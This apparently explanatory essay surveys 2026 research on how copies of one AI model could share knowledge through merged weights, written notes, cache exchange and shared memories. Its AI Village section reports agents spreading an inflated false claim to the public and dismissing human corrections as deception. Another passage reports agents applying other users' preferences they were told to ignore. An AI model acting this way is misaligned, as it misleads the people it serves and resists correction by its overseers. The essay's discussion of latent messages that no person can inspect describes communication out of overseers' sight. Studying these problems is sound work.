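Agents with separate weights learned faster than agents with shared weights in nearly every comparison, and reached a higher peak in most. Zeng and colleagues traced much of the gap on mathematics to how training weighted each role, rather than to the difficulty of learning several roles in one model. Agents that only judge or select write short outputs, and the standard formula averages over the tokens in each output, so each token in a short output counts for more. The judging and selecting roles therefore dominated the shared gradient, and the agents that solved the problems learned slowly. When the researchers corrected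 for length in one of the voting experiments, the shared weights learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak.

With separate weights, the voters and workers at the two larger sizes got worse at mathematics after their peak, as their outputs became more random. Three agents in the same role shared one adapter, and the training updated it three times per round, once for each agent. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline. Performance with the corrected shared weights also declined after its peak, so neither arrangement was clearly safer.

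Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone, then put it in every role without further training. It matched or beat the specially trained voters and the specially trained planner's team, which is the most important result for a company of copies. Only the generator and evaluator with separate weights did better, because they had learned to work together. The evaluator learned to send back answers that had run out of space, and the generator learned to finish them on the next try. Allowing the single model a longer answer closed most of that gap at the two larger sizes.

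In these experiments, specialisation helped less than one might expect, and one good model could fill most of the roles. This supports the optimists, but with some large reservations. Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment once, on small models, with no tools and no long projects. The roles were also all steps in solving a single problem. A chip designer and a contract lawyer who spend months with different material have far more to learn separately than a voter and an aggregator looking at the same equation.

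The company could also use adapters to avoid merging. It could keep one base model, store an adapter for each department, and let any copy load the one it needs. A support copy could then switch to chip design in seconds. But it would have the chip-design skills only while that adapter was loaded, so a problem that needed both departments' know-how at once would still require merging, pooled training or a conversation between two copies.

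### What the company would need

Any training requires a signal that distinguishes good work from bad. Such a signal is easy to get in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, but rarely in negotiations. The company can always train the model to predict the text of the copy's records (training on written notes is a variant of this), but then the model also learns to reproduce the copy's bad decisions. Even a reliable final result doesn't show who deserves the credit. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, agents that gave wrong answers still got the reward if their team's final answer was right.

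Merging takes very little computing. Most of the computing and memory goes to training the specialists beforehand and running them while they differ. A thousand separately trained versions of Llama-7B would need 14 terabytes of memory, compared with 14 gigabytes for a thousand identical copies. Adapters greatly reduce the memory needed, which is one reason to prefer them.

Confidentiality is harder to manage in weights than in notes. Federated averaging keeps the raw records where they are, but models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them later. If the contract-law copy trains on one client's negotiations and the company merges the result into every other copy, a support copy could in principle reveal the client's terms to a stranger. The company can't restrict access to one client's secrets in merged weights the way it can lock a folder of notes, so it would have to leave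 some of its most valuable experience out of the training.

A merged model may also fail even if every copy that went into it passed its tests. The company would have to test it again in every role, including on the rare cases that averaging is most likely to erase, and look for faults that merging has spread from one copy to all the others. It should keep the original weights and each copy's changes so that it can rebuild the merged model without a faulty copy, or subtract that copy's changes by giving them a negative α. It would then have to run the tests again.

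## What can reports and textbooks carry from one copy to another?

Written notes are easier to correct and keep confidential than merged weights. But one copy has to put a lesson into words, and another has to find those words and act on them correctly.

### From a day's work to a colleague's decision

At a million tokens a day, the chip designer that lost two days to a testing tool's false alarms has a 2-million-token record of the episode, but a colleague needs perhaps fifty words of it.

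Either the designer or an agent reading its record has to select those fifty words. The selection can go wrong because the importance of an event may only become clear later. A report written on the first evening would describe a faulty circuit, since the designer still trusted the tool.

The designer then has to state the lesson and when it applies. A report that "the testing tool gives false alarms" is too broad, because a colleague who believed it would ignore real faults. A report about a single test of one circuit is too narrow to help anyone. A useful report names the type of circuit that causes false alarms, but the designer may have seen too few cases to know exactly which circuits do.

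Next, the designer can check what it has learned by running the tool on a few circuits of that type that it knows are sound. The contract-law copy has no such test for its belief that a supplier always gives way on liability, so it could share a coincidence with the whole department as if it were a rule.

It is hard to store the note where it will be found, because a designer looking at a convincing alarm has no reason to search for notes on false ones. Some software for coding agents deals with this by attaching notes to folders. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes how Mistral Vibe loads a folder's instruction file when the agent opens something in that folder. This suits a lesson about one supplier, but a sense of which refusals are final doesn't belong in any one folder. Another system, Hermes, scans each instruction file for malicious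 commands and blocks the whole file if it finds a match, so a false match would block every lesson in the file. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* that relevant experience gets harder to find as more accumulates, and that notes that don't fit the case can make the model's behaviour worse.

Finally, the reader has to apply the note to a case the writer never saw, and what the model learned in training can get in the way. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that one model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory. Its score dropped to nearly zero when the researchers changed the names and numbers in the standard, because its memory conflicted with the new version. A copy that relied on memory would make the same mistake wherever the company's practice differed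 from the usual one.

### Do the notes help?

Researchers have tested written notes mostly as instruction files, which an agent loads when it judges them useful. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks with and without files curated by experts. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science, where success rates rose by 28.8 percentage points, and much less in software engineering and mathematics, which models already know well from training.

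Agents did much worse when they wrote their own files. In the three combinations where Li and colleagues tried this, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Sometimes the agent never opened its files, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent confidently wrote down wrong information. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment tasks, found that agents loaded their self-written files in 97.7% of attempts (excluding the model Phi-4) but rarely became more accurate.

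The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their files before attempting the task, so they had no experience to pass on and could only write down what was already in their weights. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against a company having its copies write for one another.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found a similar limit in files that describe a software project to coding agents. Model-written files summarized code that the agent could already open. They made no significant difference to success and raised costs by 20% to 23%. Files written by the projects' developers did significantly better than the model-written ones, though their 2.4% gain over having no file could have been due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues advise including only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project. *Do Context Files Help Coding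 Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness from general guidance, such as style guides, in three projects, although one way of supplying it reduced wasted test runs.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the company needs. An agent studied the records of failed attempts, wrote a candidate instruction file and tested it on new attempts. An independent reviewer, which couldn't see the writer's reasoning, then rejected files that were unusable or that no agent had opened. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote and used the files. Its success rate reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% with human-curated files. The rate was 55.9% when the agent couldn't also improve its own procedure for writing files. So a model can write useful notes for itself if it has real attempts to learn from and a way to test the result. However, the writer had the great advantage of knowing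 which task the reader would face.

### Reports, instruction files and textbooks

An instruction file covers one kind of task. A *report* is more recent and more specific, and records what one copy found today, before anyone knows who will need it. A *textbook* is general and orders its material so that a reader can work up from the basics to problems the author never considered. The false alarm might first appear in a report, be added to the instruction file for circuit testing once other designers confirm it, and later become an example in a textbook chapter on unreliable tests.

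Suppose each of the 1,000 copies writes a 2,000-token report every day and reads everyone else's. Each copy then reads about 2 million tokens a day, or about 2 billion across the company. If one editor instead reads all the reports and writes a 20,000-token digest for everyone, the editor reads 2 million tokens and the copies read 20 million in total.

| What each copy reads | Tokens per copy per day | Company total, including any editor | Shortening of the original record |
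|---|---|---|---|
| Every full record | 1 billion | 1 trillion | None |
| Every report | 2 million | 2 billion | 500 to 1 |
| One digest | 20,000 | 22 million | 50,000 to 1 |

At $4 per million tokens, reading all the reports costs about $8,000 a day, and the digest costs $88 plus the price of writing it. As with the full record, room is a tighter limit than money, since 2 million tokens is twice a standard context window. (The editor also has to read the reports in portions.)

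The digest cuts the reading about 90-fold by compressing the reports 100 to 1. That leaves 20 tokens, or about fifteen words, per report. If a lesson and its conditions take 100 tokens, the digest has room for 200 lessons a day. If each of the 1,000 copies reports one lesson a day, the editor has to drop 800, probably including the false alarm, which matters to only a handful of chip designers.

Splitting the digest by department leaves more room for each report. If each of ten departments of 100 copies has its own editor and its own 20,000-token digest, the total reading is still 22 million tokens, but the compression is only 10 to 1. However, lessons no longer reach other departments unless somebody passes them on. A single digest also gets worse as the company grows, because doubling the number of copies halves the space for each report. The total reading only doubles, though, whereas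 it would quadruple if every copy read every report.

A textbook costs more to write than a digest, so it needs many readers with the same need. Suppose writing and checking a chapter takes w tokens of work, reading it takes r, and a copy that needs the lesson would otherwise spend s tokens finding it out. With n such readers, the chapter pays for itself if

n × (s − r) > w

Say w is 500,000, r is 5,000 and s is 100,000. The chapter then saves tokens overall if at least six copies need it. If 300 support copies need it, the company saves 28 million tokens, but if only one does, the company uses 500,000 tokens to save 95,000. A thousand such chapters, each for a different need, would make a book of 5 million tokens, too long for most models to read at once. The savings also depend on each copy knowing which chapters it needs. If all 1,000 copies have to read a chapter to find out whether it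 is relevant, 55 of them must need it, rather than six, for the chapter to save as many tokens as it uses.

Shorter is often better for the reader too. Li and colleagues found that files with at most three modules worked better than larger or exhaustive collections. This counts against giving an agent a whole textbook for one task, but not against using one to prepare a copy for a new job. It may also make sense to keep more than a human textbook would. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes proposals to replace scientific papers with records made for agents, on the grounds that papers are short because human readers are slow. That argument only partly applies to the company's copies, which read quickly but still have limited room for what they read.

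### Writing for an unknown reader

Anyone writing a report has to guess what the reader doesn't know. This is easier when the writer and reader have the same weights. The contract-law copy can leave out contract law and write only about the supplier, because every colleague got the same training. It also doesn't risk writing notes that are too advanced for them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think this matters, since it found that putting a larger model's notes into a smaller model's context made the smaller model perform worse. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which fitting teaching material to the level of the model being trained led to substantial gains.

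Unlike a human author, a copy can also start a fresh agent with the same weights and none of its context, give it the draft and see where it gets stuck. If the copy has spent six months calling a database by a nickname, the fresh agent will fail to find the database, and the copy can fix the draft. A fresh agent is less useful for catching a false belief that comes from training, because it probably has the same belief.

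The larger difficulty is that the writer has to test its note on a particular task. Because the weights are identical, it knows what training the reader has had, but it doesn't know what problem the reader will face later. Suppose a customer's device fails after a skipped update. The support copy writes down the remedy and leaves out how hot the device got, which makes no difference to the customer. A chip designer might have recognised a design fault from the temperature. The support copy could test its note on a hundred fresh support agents without noticing the gap, because none of them would need the temperature either.

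### Reading into the context or into the weights

The simplest way for a copy to use a textbook is to load it into its context, where the book takes up room in every session. A 200,000-token book fills a fifth of a standard context window. The company can instead train the model on the book once and give every copy the new weights, so that copies don't need to load the book.

*Context distillation* is one way to do this training. The same model plays two parts: a teacher that has the note in its context and a student that doesn't. Training adjusts the student until it gives nearly the same probabilities for the next token as the teacher does. For a task x, a note c and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

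L = average over t of D( p(next token | x, c, y₁…y_t₋₁), p(next token | x, y₁…y_t₋₁) )

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first set comes from the teacher and stays fixed. If the note says that the testing tool gives false alarms on a certain type of circuit, the student gradually comes to respond as if it had read the note.

What the student learns depends on who writes the answers used in training. In *off-policy* distillation, the teacher writes them, so the student practises on good answers but not on recovering from its own mistakes. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes them and the teacher supplies the probabilities at each point. The student then practises in situations it will meet in use, but it gets little practice with the right approach if it never tries it.

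Hao and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems, after having the student try each one 128 times. On-policy training worked better on problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had failed all 128 times, off-policy training still taught it a good deal, while on-policy training taught it almost nothing. On-policy training also had trouble with invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", and took longer to teach them when the answers were longer. New experience from another department is more like these invented facts than like problems the model can already half solve, so a company's copies could learn very little from the textbook if it chose on-policy training.

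Hao and colleagues propose a method that finds the passage where the student's answer went wrong and has the teacher rewrite only that passage. With Qwen3-8B, it beat the strongest alternatives by 5.65% on mathematics, 2.65% on programming, and 5.60% and 7.46% on two simulated agent tasks. The mathematics and programming experiments used reference solutions as feedback, which a company often won't have for its own problems.

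A textbook also doesn't come with the questions its readers will ask. *SIEVE* (2026) generates them from a body of text and as few as three example questions. It pairs each new question with the parts of the text that apply to it and distils those parts into the weights. This is less wasteful than training with the whole text behind every question, but somebody still has to know roughly what tasks the readers will have. *Learning to Learn from Context* uses synthetic questions instead to make a model better at using whatever document it is given. It changes the names and numbers in real documents and generates questions that require reasoning over the altered text. Training on this data produced substantial gains.

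Training suits textbooks better than reports. Textbook material changes slowly and has many readers, which justifies the cost of a training run. A report about this week's faulty database would be out of date by the time training finished.

### Sending numbers instead of words

Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" once copies exchange latent representations instead of writing. But in a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*, he suggests that discrete tokens may be better, because the narrow channel forces the sender to compress what it knows into an insight. The tokens wouldn't have to be words in a human language. A reader commenting on *AGIs as collectives* agrees that a tight limit would make agents send the most important information first, but warns that perfectly compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decompress them.

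Most recent work on direct exchange uses the *KV cache*. As a model reads, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes later text, it uses the keys to find the relevant earlier tokens and then draws on their values. The cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to reread everything for each new token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that if two agents have the same weights and encode position the same way, one can add the other's cache to its own and continue almost as if it had read the other's text itself.

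*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods, estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state has room for more than 40,000. Like Hinton's trillion bits, these figures are capacities, and the information actually sent can be smaller. A receiver with the same weights could compute the cache by reading the sender's text, so sending the cache of a report saves reading time but adds no information. For Llama-7B, the cache of a 2,000-token report also takes up about a gigabyte, compared with roughly 8 kilobytes for the text.

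A sender could pass on the cache of its whole working context, including everything a report would leave out, so it wouldn't have to select what matters. But the receiver's attention would then have to cover as many tokens as if it had read the whole record, so a thousand full caches fit no better than a thousand full records. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) compresses the cache into a summary of what the receiver lacks, which was 8.5 times faster than sending text in early experiments. But compressing the cache again requires deciding what to leave out, and now no person can see what the summary omits.

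### Did the receiver use the message?

Experiments on direct exchange often report that it makes the receiver more accurate, but this doesn't prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender, because the extra machinery could help whatever the message contains. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, checked this by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question. In five tests of existing methods, the swap changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points, even though adding the channel had raised it by up to 15.44 points. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a more mixed result on a set of mathematics problems. One small model gained 15 points with the correct message and 8.33 points with a message from a different problem, so 6.67 points of the gain depended on receiving the message for the right problem.

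In many of these tests, both agents had the same question and the receiver could have answered it alone. When copies have different roles, the receiver lacks information the sender has. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested both situations with copies of one model. When only the sender had seen the facts (made-up pairs of names and code words), the receiver chose correctly among four options 100% of the time with the right cache and 23% to 25% of the time with an irrelevant one. When the receiver could have solved the problem itself, using the right cache instead of another problem's changed its accuracy by less than 2.8 points.

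So caches can carry facts between copies, but it is less clear whether they do it better than text. In the made-up-facts test, the receiver also scored 100% when it got the facts as text, although Cheng and colleagues included that only to check that the questions could be answered. With copies of another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the receiver scored 84% to 86% with the cache and almost 100% with text. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave the receiver a passage with the answer blanked out, along with the cache of a copy that had read the full passage. With a small trained adapter, the receiver did about as well as if it had read the full passage itself. It had to keep its own cache alongside the sender's, because replacing its own keys, even with very similar ones, ruined the result. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which direct exchange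 matched text but never beat it.

Channels trained to connect different models show the clearest advantages over text. Wu and colleagues had one model draft an answer and sent either the draft or its cache to another model. The cache worked better in 33 of 35 settings. In one of them, a receiver with half a billion weights scored 37.45% alone and 78.04% with help from a model sixteen times its size. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that its trained channel beat text in 33 of 36 comparisons where the receiver had no access to the sender's material. Some of this advantage may arise because small models process text poorly, in which case large copies would gain less.

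Two copies working on the same problem this afternoon could save a lot of time by sending a cache. A cache is much less suitable for a lesson that somebody may need next year, because nobody can proofread it or correct one sentence of it, and it may no longer work once the company trains the model further. If the company kept the original text, it can compute a new cache from it.

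## How much do agents gain from one another's recorded experience?

A lesson that someone may need next year has to be written down. A thousand copies of a model need a *shared memory* for this, an external memory that many agents write to and read from. Several research teams built shared memories in 2026 and measured whether they improved agents' work. An agent can also learn from its own notes, so measuring the gain from sharing requires a comparison with an agent that has only its own notes, not just with one that has none.

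### Filling gaps in an agent's experience

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, using a system called ShareMem. Each user has an agent with its own notes, and ShareMem also collects reusable procedures from all the agents into a common pool. For each task, an agent receives at most five entries from its own notes and the pool combined, so sharing doesn't give it more to read.

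In one test, 20 agents running on the same model had to choose the right action at each step on recorded web pages. Hu and colleagues gave each website's worked examples to one agent and its test tasks to another, so an agent never had its own notes on the website in its test, but another agent did. With the model Qwen 3.6-27B, agents got 36.9% of steps right without notes, 43.1% with their own notes and 47.2% when they could also use the agents' shared pool of notes. With three other models, the pool added 2.35 to 3.79 points to agents' scores with their own notes. In tests of personal assistance and programming, it added between 0.16 and 2.91 points.

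Hu and colleagues then divided the same web examples differently. When agents had their own notes on the right website for about half the tasks, the pool added only 1.3 points. With such notes for 99% of the tasks, agents scored 0.13 points lower with the pool than without it. In the imaginary company, 300 support copies that handle the same complaints would therefore gain little from each other's notes, but a copy that had just moved from contract law to support would gain more.

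### Small gains and large ones

Notes can also make agents worse. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested shared notes on questions that require web searches and other tools. Three agents built up notes on earlier questions, and the researchers then asked 301 new ones. The model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% correctly without notes, 46.8% with an agent's own notes, 50.8% with shared notes and 52.2% with both. In these figures the shared notes helped more, although the paper concludes that the agent's own notes contributed more. The researchers also tried five other memory systems with the same model. All five did worse than no notes, one of them by 6 points.

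XferAgent's lead over having no notes was 12 questions out of 301. Another result in the same paper suggests that luck could produce a lead of that size. In a test with 45 questions, Li and colleagues varied two settings that turned out not to affect which notes the agents received, yet scores ranged from 46.7% to 57.8%. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so an 11-point spread on 45 questions corresponds to about 4 points on 301, the size of XferAgent's lead.

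In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain. Their system keeps facts about a particular place in the notes of the agent that works there, and shares only procedures that could apply elsewhere. For example, an agent keeps the kettle's location in its own notes, but the procedure of filling a kettle before heating it can be shared. Four agents running on the same model learned household tasks in a text simulation, each in a different kind of setting. In layouts new to all of them, agents using Qwen3-32B completed 89.6% of tasks with their own notes, 97.1% with shared notes and 97.9% with both. In familiar layouts, adding an agent's own notes to the shared ones raised the completion rate from 96.1% to 97.4%.

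MemCo had the highest accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons with other methods, but GPT-4o-mini solved fewer planning puzzles with it (55.6%) than with no lasting memory (57.8%).

### Deciding what goes into the shared memory

MemCo shares a lesson only after enough completed tasks support it. Liao and colleagues count the tasks that support the lesson and those that contradict it, then calculate a cautious estimate of how often it holds, which is lower when there are few tasks to go on. If n tasks support the lesson and none contradict it, the estimate is

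W = n / (n + 2.7)

and the lesson enters the shared memory if W is at least 0.35. One supporting task gives 0.27, which is too low, but two give 0.43. If one task contradicts the lesson, it needs three in support. The rule pools tasks from all the agents and doesn't require more than one agent to have found the lesson useful. Two successes by the same contract-law copy would be enough to share its belief about a supplier.

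When Liao and colleagues replaced this estimate with the plain success rate, the shared memory grew from 426 records to 736 and accuracy fell by 2.3 points in familiar layouts and 1.4 points in new ones. However, agents did about equally well with thresholds that let in anywhere from 294 to 735 records.

ShareMem also scored higher with a small pool. In the programming test, a model merged and deleted entries as new lessons arrived, which left pools of 40, 17 and 1 entries for three groups of users. When the system only added entries, the pools grew to 462, 467 and 493, and the average score fell from 69.3 to 65.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates compete for the five places an agent has for notes. However, agents in that version also stopped revising their own notes, which may explain part of the fall.

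The quality of the original work seems to matter more than the size of the pool. ShareMem's agents learned the websites from correct demonstrations by people. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, the advantage of sharing fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. This second condition is more realistic for a company's copies, which would mostly have their own attempts to learn from.

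Filtering the attempts recovers some of the benefit. In a version where agents started with no notes, Hu and colleagues kept only attempts with at least 90% of steps correct. Agents then scored 39.0% with the shared pool and 36.2% with their own notes. But the filter only works where somebody knows which steps were correct.

### Notes written by a different model

All these systems shared notes between agents running on the same model. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also passed notes between different models. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved 52.2% of a set of mathematics problems without notes and 60.0% with notes from its own earlier attempts. With notes from a 32-billion-weight model in the same family, it solved only 50.6%. Llama-3-8B's score fell further with the larger model's notes, from 27.4% to 18.8%. Chang and colleagues think notes mix knowledge about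 the task with habits that suit only the model that wrote them. Copies of one model should largely avoid this problem.

Chang and colleagues' solution has both models try the same problem, compare the better attempt with the worse one, and write down what to do and what to avoid. With these notes, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67.0% of the mathematics problems. Its average score over four tests of mathematics and programming was 71.6%, compared with 59.8% when it used only notes from its own attempts.

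They also compared two attempts by the same model, as two copies could. The average was then 67.5%, so copies might get much of the benefit without a second model. But all of this improvement over ordinary notes came from the two programming tests, and nearly all of it from one of them. The method also needs two attempts at the same problem, which copies in different departments would rarely have, and a way to tell which attempt is better.

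### More colleagues or more practice?

How the gain grows with the number of agents is less clear. Li and colleagues tested XferAgent with notes from two, four and eight agents, and accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40.4% to 47.2% and then 55.0%. But each agent had practised on 20 questions, so the eight agents had done four times as much practice as the two. One agent that had done all the practice itself might have scored just as well. The company would still have a reason to share notes, because eight copies can do the practice in an eighth of the time.

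*FedAgentKE* (Li, Bai and Song, 2026) reports some of the largest gains, from a system in which three agents exchange lessons in rounds. After each round, the agents send summaries of what they learned to a server, which groups similar lessons, keeps the best of each group and sends the collection back. On 300 programming problems, the scores of agents using the OpenHands software rose from 29.3% to 36.0% after one round and 44.7% after two. On general questions, the scores of agents using the SmolAgents software rose from 41.2% to 74.6% after five rounds.

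These figures compare the agents with the original agent, which exchanged nothing. They don't show how well an agent would have done after five rounds with only its own notes, so some of the improvement may come from repeated practice. XferAgent's score has a similar weakness. It rose from 56.4% to 74.5% over three passes through the same questions, but a question counted as solved if an agent had ever got it right, so the score could never fall.

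### How different were the agents' jobs?

The agents in each of the five studies did the same kind of work and differed, if at all, in which examples they had seen.

| Study | Models sharing notes | What differed between agents | Gain over an agent's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, ShareMem | Copies of one | Websites | 4.1 points |
| Li and colleagues, XferAgent | Copies of one | Difficulty of the questions | 5.3 points |
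| Liao and colleagues, MemCo | Copies of one | Household settings | 8.2 points |
| Chang and colleagues, MemCollab | Different models | Only the model | 7.0 points |
| Li and colleagues, FedAgentKE | Copies of one | Random share of the tasks | Not measured |

Each gain was measured on one test with one model, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Li and colleagues describe XferAgent's agents as heterogeneous, but in the test with two to eight agents, the agents used the same model with different software connecting it to its tools.

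MemCo comes closest to testing agents in different roles, since an agent that has learned to work in kitchens has to work in a bathroom. But cleaning a cloth before putting it away takes the same steps in both rooms. A chip designer and a contract lawyer share far fewer procedures, so most of what either could write down would be useless to the other.

One ShareMem result suggests that more might carry over than this implies. When no agent had notes on the website being tested, an agent's own notes from other websites still raised its score by 6.2 points, more than the shared pool then added. Some of what an agent learns on one site is evidently about using websites in general. Copies in different departments may also learn general lessons about using tools or checking their work, though none of these studies tested that.

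### False entries in the AI Village

Laboratory tests mostly use tasks with known answers, so a false note soon leads to a measurable failure. In ordinary work, the note may go unnoticed and spread. In the AI Village, an experiment run by the research group AI Digest, 27 agents work eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. They run on different models and share a group chat and documents. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following them as an outside observer.

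Each agent starts a session with its memory file in its context and updates the file after every 40 actions. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Kozobarich found that this process preserves conclusions better than the reasoning behind them or any doubts about them. An agent may read that it has resolved an issue but be unable to tell how thoroughly it checked.

One false memory entry became more exaggerated as agents passed it on. The agents had built a tool to check whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and wrote in memory that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million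 people. A link from the memory entry to the original email would have let a later agent discover the mistake.

Correcting a false entry can be difficult even when a person knows the truth. In another case, agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents thought they were being deceived. Their logs were evidence only that they had searched, but one of them later wrote a history praising the group because it "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

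Many true entries had no effect because nobody read them. The agents wrote guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and they rediscovered lessons that were already in their documents. They can now search the Village's history, but Kozobarich reports that the history still isn't part of how they work.

These incidents come from an experiment without a control group, so we can't infer from them how often shared memory misleads agents. Hu and colleagues measured one kind of error, in which an agent applies an entry that is true only for somebody else. They gave agents other users' preferences, labelled with those users' names, and told the agents not to apply them. In about 3.4% of the failures where an agent had seen such preferences, it had used one anyway. For one model, Gemma, the figure was 10.7% in the programming test. The true rate may be higher, because Hu and colleagues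 used a model to judge these cases and counted only those where it reached the same verdict three times.

### Imitation on a public wiki

A shared memory also passes on habits that nobody chose to record. In June 2026, many AI agents taking a timed test at OpenAI began using a small public wiki to leave each other questions and answers. Most were active for only an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, so earlier agents could influence later ones only through the wiki's pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits made under 1,201 usernames.

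The agents copied what they could see, roughly in proportion to how much of it there was. A page that filled 20 of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits had about a one-in-five chance of being the next page an agent wrote on. Among equally visible pages, once a few agents had written on a page, having more made little difference to its chances. Usernames spread the same way. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones.

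De Marzo and colleagues also studied 17 choices of wording, such as whether to call the fourth question "R4" or "#4". If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, the probability that an agent writes form A is approximately

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. These two numbers measure the agent's own habits. For terms coined on the wiki they add up to only 0.09 on average, so wording depended almost entirely on what was already there. For habits such as capital letters they add up to 0.28, because the model has its own preferences. When the page and the recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Each page therefore became fairly consistent, while different pages settled on different conventions.

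The imitation helped by giving agents a common vocabulary and gathering them on a few pages where they could find help. De Marzo and colleagues worry that whoever writes first could also steer the group, even on what the right answer is. Their evidence for this is indirect, because an agent loses nothing by copying "R4", which is no better than "#4", but can sometimes check an answer before copying it. The logs also record only what was visible to the agents, which may not be what they read.

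*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested copying in a game where players searched for the location with the highest payoff and could imitate one another's guesses. Agents based on language models copied more often than any other kind of player, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it did was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two kinds of agent that used statistical search methods. The language-model agents seem to have given too little weight to payoffs when copying guesses.

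A company should therefore be careful about treating a popular record as a good one, since copies may use it mainly because it is easy to see. XferAgent instead tracks how tasks turn out when a given note is in an agent's context, and gives priority to notes with better results. Without this, its score fell to 48.2%, the same as with no notes, although luck could explain much of that drop too.

### Which records are likely to help?

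The best predictor of how much an agent gains from a record is whether it deals with something the agent is about to do and hasn't done before. MemCo's results show how much it matters that notes fit the task at hand. Agents did worse when the software always gave them five of their own notes and five shared ones than when it chose notes to fit the current step. The difference was 10.7 points in familiar layouts and 16.1 points in new ones, even though the fixed selection gave agents more to read. But a simple label for where a note applies may not be enough. Putting notes from the same website first, instead of ranking by similarity of content alone, raised ShareMem's score by 0.94 points with one model and lowered it by 0.20 with another.

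There is also fairly good evidence that a record helps more if it comes from work that somebody has checked and leaves out details that apply only to its writer. There is less evidence that a record should state its source and any remaining doubts. That advice rests mainly on what went wrong in the AI Village, and none of the five laboratory studies compared records with and without this information.

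By these standards, the chip designer's note about false alarms is an excellent record, since other designers will use the same tool and many of them won't have met the problem. The contract lawyer's note about a supplier is harder to check and useful to fewer colleagues. The lawyer's sense of which refusals are final would probably never get into a shared memory like MemCo's, which needs each lesson to have stated conditions and a clear result that can be counted.

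## Which human coordination problems would shared goals remove?

Weights, notes and shared memories only help if the agent that knows something passes it on. Human employees often have reasons to withhold what they know. An engineer may keep a trick to herself because it makes her hard to replace, and a department head may hide a failed project until after the budget meeting. If copies have no such reasons, a company of copies avoids this problem, which better notes can't solve.

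Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks shared goals would let companies grow larger. Dai (2019) explains in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that large companies have advantages such as spreading their fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Dai attributes most of this coordination cost to differences in what people value. He argues that almost all of it would disappear if every worker were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wants, and he sees no purely economic reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run everything.

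Dai gives no formula, but a simple model shows how much depends on the word "almost". Suppose each worker adds b dollars of output a year, and keeping any two workers coordinated costs c dollars a year. With n workers, the company's surplus is

b × n − c × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose each new worker adds b dollars of value but has to coordinate with all n existing workers, at a cost of c dollars each. Adding workers stops being worthwhile when n reaches b/c. If b is $100,000 and c is $100, the limit is 1,000 workers. If shared goals remove 90% of c, the limit rises to 10,000, and if they remove 99%, it rises to 100,000. These numbers are only illustrative, because real workers don't have to coordinate with every colleague. But if the remaining costs still grow faster than the workforce, there will still be a limit, though a higher one.

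### The costs Dai blames on differing values

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists these problems without explaining them. The most familiar is the *principal-agent problem*, the loss that arises when someone acts for another person but has different aims and knows things the other doesn't. For example, a lawyer paid by the hour may know that a case could settle this week but earn more by prolonging it. The client loses only because the lawyer has both different aims and more knowledge. A lawyer who shared the client's aims would settle even if the client knew little about the case. Copies that shared the client's aims could therefore know more than the client without doing any harm.

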